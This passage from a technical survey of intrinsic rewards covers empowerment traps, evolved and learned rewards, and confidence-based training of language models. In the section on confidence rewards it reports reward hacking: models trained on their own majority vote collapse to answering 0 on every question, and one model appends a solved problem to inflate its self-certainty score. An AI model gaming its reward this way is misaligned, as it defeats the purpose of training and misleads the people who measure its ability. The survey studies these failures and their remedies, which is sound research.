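| Dusty (wheels spin half the time) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Icy (slides at random) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises path variety with α = 1 prefers the ice, which is worthless to a robot that seeks control. The last two columns match here, but they would not in every situation. In the corner, for example, bumping into either of the two walls has the same outcome, although the two moves are different actions. Empowerment there is 1.58 bits, while the path formula gives 2 bits unless the designer removes blocked moves from the robot's list.

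An agent that measures path variety can work out a state's value from the values of the states that follow, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its parts. Mutual information lacks this mathematical advantage because it does not add up this way, as the exclusive-or example shows.

Maximising path variety also produces livelier behaviour. A simulated ant that did this walked, jumped, turned and rotated, whereas one rewarded for speed to the right ended up only running to the right. The first ant also had a reason to stay upright, because falling over ended the run and prevented any further variety. But the principle can lead to a trap that Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the grand roulette. A gambler who finds a wheel with a vast number of possible bets could play forever, since every bet and spin adds a new path.

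### Dials, wide swings and empty messages

An object with many settings is empowerment's equivalent of the roulette wheel. Suppose the mapping robot finds a dial that it can turn to any of 100 positions in one action. The dial offers log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, compared with 2 bits in an open cell. A robot rewarded for the control it exercises will turn the dial at random forever, while one rewarded for potential control will stay beside it. Both will continue even after learning how the dial works, whereas a robot rewarded for learning progress would stop.

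Anything that keeps a record makes the problem worse. Belikov describes a robot with a notebook in which every past action remains readable. If the robot writes one of 26 letters at each step, ten steps of gibberish yield about 47 bits. Ji and colleagues avoid such traps in Crafter by considering only the inventory, but this works only because they knew the game well enough to choose the right variables.

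Another failure comes from actions that vary continuously, such as how far to swing an arm. If the arm's final position is the intended swing plus some random error, and both follow normal distributions, the mutual information is

½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

where σ is the spread of the swings and N that of the error. With an error of 1 cm, swings with a spread of 10 cm yield 3.3 bits and swings with a spread of 20 cm yield 4.3. An agent can therefore earn about one more bit each time it doubles its range, whether or not the wider movements achieve anything. If the error shrinks to zero, the value becomes infinite.

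Designers can limit the range and add noise to the actions or observations. Garg and colleagues add a small fixed amount of noise to every action. Without it, two skills that follow almost identical routes count as fully distinct, so the measure reaches its maximum almost everywhere. The noise makes nearby routes overlap, so the agent has to learn skills whose routes are further apart to score higher.

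Two agents that can communicate can satisfy each other's signals without doing anything useful. In Belikov's example, one agent sends a random message, which need not refer to anything, and the other always replies predictably, for example by repeating it. Then they swap roles. Each reply reveals exactly which message the sender chose, so with 256 possible messages, each sender gets 8 bits per exchange.

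Other agents might also break a fixation by competing for the dial or disturbing it. Belikov warns that the agents could instead divide the toys among themselves, so that each has its own to control.

### Would limited energy break the fixation?

Belikov doubts that an agent can escape these traps through a better signal alone, since every reward based on information has a similar weakness. People who love video games eventually stop to eat, and he proposes giving artificial agents the same need. Each action uses energy, and food restores it. As energy runs low, movements become weaker and less predictable, which reduces empowerment. An agent that looks far enough ahead should then seek food without any direct reward for eating.

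In the proposed design, the agent's effective action is

m(e)a + σ(e)ε

where a is the intended action, e the energy level as a share of the maximum, and ε random noise. One suggested setting makes m equal to e, except at very low energy, and σ equal to −ln e up to a limit. Suppose that intended actions have a standard deviation of 1 and that the agent's next position is simply its effective action. Its mutual information is then about 3.1 bits at 90 per cent energy and 0.3 bits at 50 per cent. With numbers like these, an agent would have good reason to recharge long before it ran out.

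The argument explains why an agent would leave the dial, but not why it would do anything new afterwards. Low energy makes every action less reliable, so the dial may still offer more control than the rest of the building at any charge level. The robot could shuttle between the dial and its dock, and if turning the dial used little energy, it would seldom need to leave. Belikov's description of the expected cycle, in which the agent forages, plays and returns to base, allows for this. The design also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because an agent that considers only the next step has no reason to leave for food until it is too late.

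Belikov's September 2026 paper is a research agenda and reports no results for this idea. It proposes a predator-prey world containing a controllable toy, and would record how long agents spend on the toy, how much of the world they cover and how low their energy falls before they set off for food. The most informative comparison would be with agents whose energy does not affect their movement. If those agents left the toy just as often, limited energy would not be what ended the fixation. The Crafter agents already show that a signal for control can produce survival behaviour in a demanding world, but their empowerment was restricted to the inventory, so they never had to choose between a useless toy and staying alive.

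## Rewards that are evolved or learned instead of designed

People chose to limit the Crafter agents' empowerment to their inventory, and every signal so far has required a similar human judgement, whether about a set point, the price of a token or which details of an image to ignore. A signal that suits one agent can also leave another stuck if its senses or surroundings differ. Some researchers therefore use a search to choose the signal. They try many reward formulas, let agents learn from each, and keep the formula whose agents do best.

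### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. They start with an agent that has a fixed way of learning, a space of reward functions it could learn from, and a distribution of environments it might live in. A separate fitness measure F scores each lifetime as a whole. The optimal reward function is

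r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all reward functions r in the space

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment. The agent itself receives only r. For the mapping robot, fitness might be the floor area mapped after a week, and the candidate rewards might mix battery charge and novelty in different proportions.

The space also includes rewards given directly for fitness, such as one point for each square metre mapped. By definition, the optimal reward produces at least as much fitness on average as these do. Experiments are needed to find out whether it ever produces more.

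During its lifetime, the agent learns facts about its own environment, such as where the charging dock is. The search over rewards can use only facts that hold across environments, such as that a flat battery ends the mapping.

### Boxes and worms

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. Closed boxes contained food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on its next move because the food escaped once the box was fully open. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

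Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and box positions. They compared the best of these with the best one that depended on eating alone:

| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
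| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, whether or not it then eats. Agents that learned from it ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average, longer than the average trip to the other box. Agents that learned from some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

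In a second version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, so agents with that reward spent the foodless period learning where the boxes were and how to open them. They could then get the food as soon as it appeared.

The second experiment put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could not see a worm without standing on it. It planned with a learned world model that wrongly treated its current observation as all it needed to know, so the model predicted food in places where the bird had already eaten it. The candidate rewards had the form

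r = a × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is a curiosity signal based on how recently the bird did something, one of the ingredients of novelty in Berlyne's account.

| Reward | Weight on food (a) | Weight on recency (b) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
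| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best reward, the bird earned 0.89 for an action it had not taken for ten steps, six times as much as for a meal. The bird searched the corridors systematically and ate a worm about every 24 steps. This bonus recovered whenever the bird stayed away, so it did not fade over the bird's life as a bonus that shrank with every visit would have.

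### Why fitness can be a poor reward

An agent with enough time, a stable world and an adequate view of it could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. The best reward differs from fitness because it compensates for what the agent lacks. In the box world, the agent's life was too short to learn everything from meals, and in the worm world, the bird had no memory of which corridors it had checked. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who made the same argument about people. Someone who fully understood the world would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible, but because people lack that understanding, evolution does better by making them value eating and sex.

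This is why reward shaping, a common and safer technique, would not have helped the bird. In the strict sense, reward shaping adds hints that speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged. Given the bird's faulty model, its best policy under the food reward was to get stuck, so the bird needed a reward that changed the policy.

The size of the improvement depends as much on the bird's limitations as on the reward. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could have searched well if rewarded only for food, so a separate reward should help less as agents become better at learning.

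### Intrinsic and extrinsic as ends of a continuum

Singh and colleagues conclude from these results that evolution made both exploring and eating rewarding from the start of an animal's life because they raised fitness across many environments. Eating contributes to fitness quickly, while play contributes less directly, through skills that the animal may use much later. Even sex only predicts evolutionary success, so no reward is completely direct. Barto, Singh and Lewis therefore conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no hard and fast feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals.

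The box rewards illustrate the continuum. The reward for being fed is close to fitness, and the reward for a half-open box is one step further away. The bird's recency bonus is even further away, since most of the actions it rewards don't lead to a worm.

The argument concerns where rewards come from and what they are for. It does not rule out other distinctions, such as whether an agent computes the signal from its own experience. The reward for being fed is intrinsic by Belikov's definition, although it belongs near the extrinsic end of this continuum.

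### Learning the reward during training

Trying every candidate is feasible for seven numbers in a small grid, but not for a reward that depends on camera images. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with small adjustments made while the agent learns. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and a second network, with parameters η, that computes an intrinsic reward. Each round of training has four steps:

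1. The agent acts in its environment and records what happened.
2. It adjusts its policy from θ to θ′, in the direction that raises the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward.
3. It estimates how a different intrinsic reward would have changed θ′, and how that change would have affected the task reward alone.
4. It adjusts η in the direction that would have raised the task reward.

The third step uses the chain rule:

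∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J × ∇_η θ′

where J is the expected return from the task reward. Suppose that a slightly larger intrinsic reward for turning left would have made a left turn 2 percentage points more likely, and that each extra point adds 0.5 to the task score. The larger reward would then have added 1 to the score, so the agent increases it.

Zheng and colleagues added this method to a standard learner on 15 Atari games. It improved the score on all 15, by more than ten per cent on nine. The comparison favoured their method, because they searched over its own settings for each game and reported the best results, while the standard learner kept its default settings. Their tests on five simulated walking and running bodies were fairer because they did not tune the method for each body. The task reward arrived only every 20 steps, and the method helped on four bodies and did worse on the fifth,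 a four-legged "ant". On three bodies, policies that learned from the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as those that used both rewards, and on one they did better, so the network had learned a usable substitute for the task reward.

### What learned rewards contain

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, moved closer to the original framework. They trained the reward network over many lifetimes. Each lifetime began with a new random policy that learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and the network's aim was to raise the task reward over the whole lifetime. The network could also read the agent's full history. In grid worlds, it learned several kinds of knowledge:

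- **When to stop exploring.** If a hidden goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime, the network rewarded unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then rewarded going straight there. Visit counts and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module kept the agent exploring.
- **What to try.** Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. The network discouraged B and had the agent try both A and C before settling on the better one. Always choosing C would earn 0.25 per visit on average, while the better of A and C is worth about 0.40, so the trial pays for itself over a long life.
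- **What has to come first.** When the objects were in locked boxes, the network rewarded collecting a key, although the key had no value in the task. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open a box.
- **When the world will change.** The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent's current habit, which made its choices more varied and helped it adapt.

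Curiosity thus emerged only where it was useful, without anyone writing a formula for it. The rewards also worked for agents with reversed controls, extra diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. Transferring a learned policy instead worked better with the original controls but poorly when they were reversed. A reward specifies what to achieve, so each new agent can learn how to achieve it with the actions available to it.

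### Searches since 2025

Recent work varies the measure of fitness used to judge rewards. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) judges them by how closely the resulting model matches observed data. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) learns to adjust the rewards used to train language models. It keeps these adjustments close to strict shaping, which is safer but leaves little freedom to change which policies rank highest.

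Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define fitness as the average score in 25 environments where the agent never trains. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 60 sets of reward weights at a time, trains a policy with each in a single environment, and moves towards the weights that scored well in the other 25. In new environments with different masses, friction or gravity, these policies beat a standard learner on all four simulated bodies. On a one-legged hopper, the average score rose from 622 to 1,674. But 100 rounds of 60 candidates required up to 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the standard learner. The system also kept the best of 60 policies in each round, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the benefit of this selection from that of better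 rewards.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use no task score. Language models write a population of rewards as short programs, and the system trains one policy on each. It then tests every policy on every reward. A reward survives if the policy trained on it scores higher on that reward than every other policy and random actions. One language-model role, the Planner, reviews the whole population and suggests what to try next, and another role writes the code.

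A simulated cheetah trained on the surviving rewards learned to run backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. To test whether such behaviours were useful, Bolouri and colleagues took 15 policies evolved in a card-handling world and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller had a win rate of 62 per cent against policies trained from scratch for 20,000. Policies evolved without the Planner reached 53 per cent. These win rates do not account for the computation used in evolution, which is worthwhile only if many later tasks reuse the same policies.

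### Behaviour without any reward

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) removes the reward as well. The experiment simulates a body moving in a dish with food in one area. A simple built-in command pushes the body towards a rough estimate of the food's position, and a small controller adds its own push. The controller has 20 parameters in the worlds that require sensing. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body.

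No controller receives a reward or observes its remaining lifetime. Selection works because controllers that spend more time near food last longer and so have more chances to be copied. A controller that spends 40 per cent of its time near food lasts about 1.6 times as long as one that never finds any, and one that spends 86 per cent of its time there lasts about 5.5 times as long.

Shkolnikov ran populations of 2,048 lineages in three worlds, with three random seeds for each condition:

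- In the first world, the rough estimate was fairly accurate. Selection found a constant backward push that kept the body too slow to turn, so that it settled just inside the feeding area. This used no sensing at all, and a hand-built steering controller did better.
- In the second, the estimate was out of date. The controllers evolved to steer by a local food signal and spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near food in the three runs. The best constant push managed 41 per cent.
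- In the third, Shkolnikov reversed the food signal from left to right after the controllers had adapted to it. Populations that could no longer evolve fell below 1 per cent. Those that continued to evolve recovered to above 41 per cent in all three runs.

The experiment shows that useful, changing behaviour can arise from consequences alone. It is weaker evidence for evolved intrinsic signals, because selection acted directly on behaviour. The individual controllers did not learn or compute a signal of how well they were doing, so the "drive" belongs to the population and the body it occupies.

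Shkolnikov also proposes a much larger architecture, in which an "artificial id" would decide which pursuits an AI agent should continue, stop or change, and a language model, the "ego", would plan how to carry them out. Shkolnikov has not tested this combination. The dish does not show that such a drive could work across different kinds of task, use tools or carry over from one task to the next.

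### Who chooses the fitness measure?

Critics can object that evolving or learning rewards only moves the design problem, since someone must still choose the fitness measure and the environments. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar point about biology, arguing that theories tracing rewards to set points, and set points to evolution, still need an account of the evolutionary process itself.

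Singh and colleagues chose how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. They included the recency bonus because they expected exploration to help, and the search then found the bonus's weight. Shkolnikov concedes that living longer near food is a fitness criterion for the population. *Habitats* has no task score, but its survival rule still favours rewards that a policy can learn quickly, whether or not the resulting behaviour is useful.

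Defining fitness can be difficult. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes several definitions for simulated agents with genes. One rewards an agent at each step for every living relative, in proportion to their genetic similarity. Another rewards increases in the amount of shared genetic material. In a stable population, only the first continues to give rewards, so the two could favour very different behaviour.

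Searching for a reward still requires the designer to define success, but it is worthwhile when success is easier to recognise than to bring about. A designer who knew only that worms mattered would have rewarded eating, and the bird would have caught about one worm in its life. The search used only a count of worms to find a reward that worked hundreds of times better. However, it took thousands of lifetimes, many of them failures, so the method suits simulations much better than physical robots.

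The choice of environments is harder to get right, because a search exploits whatever they have in common. The learned reward that anticipated each swap depended on swaps coming at regular intervals. Usaratniwart and colleagues' policies still worked when one physical property went beyond the range used in the search, but did much worse when two did. If every simulated building had its dock at the north end, a search for the mapping robot's reward could settle on one for driving north when the battery is low. That reward would score perfectly in the simulated buildings but fail in a building with its dock at the south end.

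## Training language models on their own confidence

Training a language model to reason usually relies on an answer key or a set of tests for its code to measure success. People have to write these, and nobody could write them for problems beyond human ability. A confidence reward replaces the answer key with a number computed from the model's own outputs, such as its certainty as it writes or the agreement among its attempts at a question.

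Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, cite evidence that language models are less confident on unfamiliar problems and that their confident answers are more often right. Rewarding a model for confidence should therefore, on average, favour correct answers. The method needs only questions, without their answers, so a model can even train on the questions it is about to be tested on.

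### Three measures of confidence

Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary V. Zhao and colleagues' reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

C = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| pₜ(j))

Here T is the length of the answer, pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t, and U gives every token the same probability. Self-certainty is zero for a model that guesses at random.

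Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reward low entropy instead. Averaged over the answer, the reward is

R = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same predictions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, one prediction might give a single token probability 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, while another gives two tokens 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. The first has lower entropy (0.85 bits against 1.14), but the second has higher self-certainty (1.84 bits against 1.30). Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it rises sharply when unlikely tokens get very low probabilities, even if two likely tokens are evenly matched.

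The third measure uses only the final answers, not the probabilities. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question many times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

### One training step

All three rewards fit the same training method, group relative policy optimisation:

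1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The chosen formula gives each answer a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each answer an "advantage".
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model answers 12 three times and 15 once, with the following scores:

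| Final answer | Self-certainty | Advantage | Vote reward | Advantage | Mean entropy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | −1.07 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| 12 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | −0.53 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.6 | −1.07 |
| 15 | 19 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.1 | 1.60 |

The vote pushes the model towards 12, but the other two rewards push it towards 15 because the model wrote that answer with the most confidence.

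### Results beside verified answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with each of three rewards. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
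| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, training with the answer key worked slightly better than training with self-certainty and about as well as training with voting. Self-certainty worked best on code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result on code to rewarding the whole chain of reasoning rather than only the final answer.

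Zuo and colleagues used voting to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent, training it on the same 30 problems without their answers. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, close to the result of training on the test's own answer key, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the entropy reward matched or outperformed the same model given standard training on 60,000 labelled examples.

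Part of the gain comes from better presentation, so its size overstates how much mathematics the models learned. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that after 20 steps of training on a confidence reward, Qwen2.5-3B's correct MATH500 answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but its correct answers in any format had slipped from 291 to 289. In Zuo and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems before training, compared with 36.3 per cent of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut this average to 624 and raised accuracy to 71.2 per cent, so the model had probably been rambling on problems it could already solve. The comparison between rewards is still fair, because training with an answer key also teaches a model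 to finish its answers properly.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong number five times and the correct one three times. Majority voting then rewards the five wrong answers and penalises the three correct ones.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full round of training moves it to

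p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous policy. A single real update goes only part of the way. With β = 1 and a wrong answer that starts at 5/8, the error grows quickly:

| Rounds of training | Probability of the wrong answer | Expected votes for it, out of eight | Chance that the correct answer wins the next vote outright |
|---|---|---|---|
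| 0 | 62.5% | 5.0 | 14% |
| 1 | 82% | 6.6 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92% | 7.4 | 0.01% |

The correct answer could win the vote by chance at the start, but only rarely after one round. With an answer key, the same formula would have raised the probability of the correct answer from 37.5 to 62 per cent in the first round. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving it every time.

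Wrong answers do less harm to training when they differ from one another. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of problems, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of attempts, so most wrong attempts differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Voting therefore does the most harm on questions where many attempts make the same mistake.

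### Gains followed by collapse

With enough training, a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote can learn to earn the reward without answering correctly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 17,398 competition problems. At first it improved as fast as a model trained with an answer key. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75 per cent of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed while its reward jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which maximises the reward because its answers then always match the majority.

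*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two answers from Qwen2.5-3B that earned the full reward. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel.

Rewards based on certainty fail in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found that performance generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, and that models already trained to follow instructions gained little. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind. In a study of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, He and colleagues compared five confidence rewards. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.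 Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and voting rewards, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

Small training sets avoid the collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, voting stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a question, and the reward then stops changing it. This supports using voting as Zuo and colleagues did, on a short list of test questions, rather than to train on ever more data.

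Freezing the reward can help or hurt, depending on what stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the self-certainty of the model in training. By about step 100, the trained model was raising its score by appending an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Shafayat and colleagues instead froze the original model's majority answer to each question, and training stayed stable. A fixed scorer can overrate text unlike any it has seen. When the fixed answers differ from question to question, the model gains no advantage by answering 0 every time.

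Other remedies make it harder for a model to earn reward for consistent but wrong answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, and its votes stayed accurate where ordinary voting declined sharply. A model that always answered 0 would still pass this check, so the method makes collapse less likely but does not remove the incentive for it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can overrule a wrong majority answer. This depends on outside evidence again, and some questions cannot be checked this way. A simpler remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems were enough to identify when performance peaked.

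### New ability or sharper habits?

He et al. argue that confidence rewards only sharpen what a model already tends to do. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. Training strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong, in 22 cases and changed whether the answer was correct in only three.

The strongest evidence for sharpening comes from *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, which improved a model's performance in mathematics, logic and coding with one unlabelled problem and about ten training steps. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model three subjects. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the paper used a model pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test questions.

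Sharpening the answers to each problem separately cannot explain all of the gains, though. If voting only taught a model to always give its majority answer, the model could not become more accurate than its original majority. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 attempts was right 66.4 per cent of the time before training, but its single answers were right 83.4 per cent of the time afterwards. He et al. also found that training on any one of six problems where the model's most confident answer was mostly wrong could correct its answers to two other problems.

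Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. Each training update combines many questions and changes parameters they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong votes pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the useful part of the update added up. In five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from an answer key, within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues estimate that an update from voting raised the chance of a correct answer even on 82 per cent of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

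Errors in the rewards cancel only if they differ from question to question. Randomly reversing 20 per cent of the answer key's rewards did not change the direction of the update. Reversing the same share according to the length of the answer reduced the match with the original direction from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means unrelated. Self-certainty matched less well than voting, at 0.97 even after a correction for length, because it favours confident answers to every question. By this standard, a habit of giving 0 as the answer is especially harmful, since it pushes the update the same way on every question.

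In these runs, training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer it could already reach by pooling many, but it also corrected some wrong majorities. After 20 steps, it had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training with an answer key. When the model could pool 64 attempts, training on votes added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from the key. Of 66 hard test problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

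Wilson and colleagues' account explains the early gains better than the later collapse. This is because they did not analyse training beyond step 20, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still said that the lack of a formal framework for when a model's own labels are reliable was an obstacle to designing these methods.

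### Certainty and curiosity

A confidence reward increases with an agent's certainty, whereas a curiosity signal based on information gain rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain because of new evidence. If the mapping robot were rewarded for confident predictions, it would stay forever at the lamp whose pattern it had already learned. It could also become more confident without observing anything, as a language model can by repeating a phrase.

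Confidence rewards and curiosity bonuses for language models can be exact opposites. One of the confidence rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average log probability of an answer's tokens. Dai and colleagues used the same quantity with its sign reversed as a curiosity bonus. They could encourage unlikely answers because their training still penalised answers that didn't match an answer key.

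R-Zero, a system described by He and colleagues, trains two models with different aims. The first writes questions and is rewarded most when the second's answers to a question agree with each other about half the time. The second is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. The first therefore learns to write questions that leave the second uncertain, and the second learns to answer them consistently, whether or not its majority answer is right.

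## Whether several signals can share one scale

Suppose the mapping robot's battery is low and the nearest corridor is unmapped. Its homeostatic reward favours returning to the dock, its curiosity signal favours exploring the corridor, and its economy signal favours standing still, but the robot can do only one of these.

Some researchers combine all of an agent's signals into a single number, so that the agent can take the action with the highest total. Others hold that an agent should settle some conflicts by ranking the signals or by setting a fixed limit. They disagree about whether enough of one thing, such as new knowledge, can always make up for the loss of another, such as the last of the battery's charge.

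### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine several signals into one number is a weighted sum, which multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The weights, chosen by the designer, determine how much of one signal the robot will give up to gain another. If a mapped cell has a weight of 2 and a point of charge has a weight of 1, the robot will use up to two points of charge to map a cell. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms learn from one number, so a weighted sum works with all of them.

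LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, builds a design for a whole agent around such a sum. A cost module computes the agent's discomfort in state s as

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The terms ICᵢ are intrinsic costs with fixed formulas. Some might measure excessive force on a robot's body, dangerous heat or low energy reserves, while others might fall when the robot meets something new. The terms TCⱼ are learned predictions of later intrinsic costs. Before acting, the agent simulates a plan with its world model and calculates how small changes would alter the total discomfort. It can then improve the plan step by step, which is much harder with a ranked list of needs.

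The formulas for the intrinsic costs are fixed, but a module called the configurator adjusts their weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator raised the weight on energy steeply as the battery ran down, the weighted sum would behave much like a priority rule. If it set that weight to zero, the agent would ignore an empty battery. The design therefore leaves the hardest part of arbitration to the configurator, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train that module among the unsolved problems.

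### Preference and information in the same units

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, offers a common unit for needs and curiosity. It starts from the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their long-run surprise low. An outcome's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's own model. To choose between actions, the agent looks for the lowest expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form:

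G(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,a) ‖ Q(s|a))]

Here P̃(o) is a probability that encodes how much the agent prefers to observe o. Q(s|a) is the agent's prediction of the state of the world after action a, and Q(s|o,a) is the same prediction revised after observing o. The first term is small when the action leads to preferred observations. The second term subtracts the expected information gain. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so the agent can add them in bits.

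Suppose the robot's preferences give a charged battery a probability of 0.9 and a flat one 0.1, and don't depend on what the map shows. Driving to the dock leaves the robot charged but provides no new information, so G is 0.15 bits. A detour would reveal four map cells, worth 1 bit each, but leave the battery flat. Its G is 3.32 − 4, or −0.68 bits, which is lower, so the robot takes the detour. If the preferences gave a flat battery a probability of one in a million, the detour's G would be 15.9 bits and the robot would dock. Even then, the robot would take a detour that revealed 20 cells.

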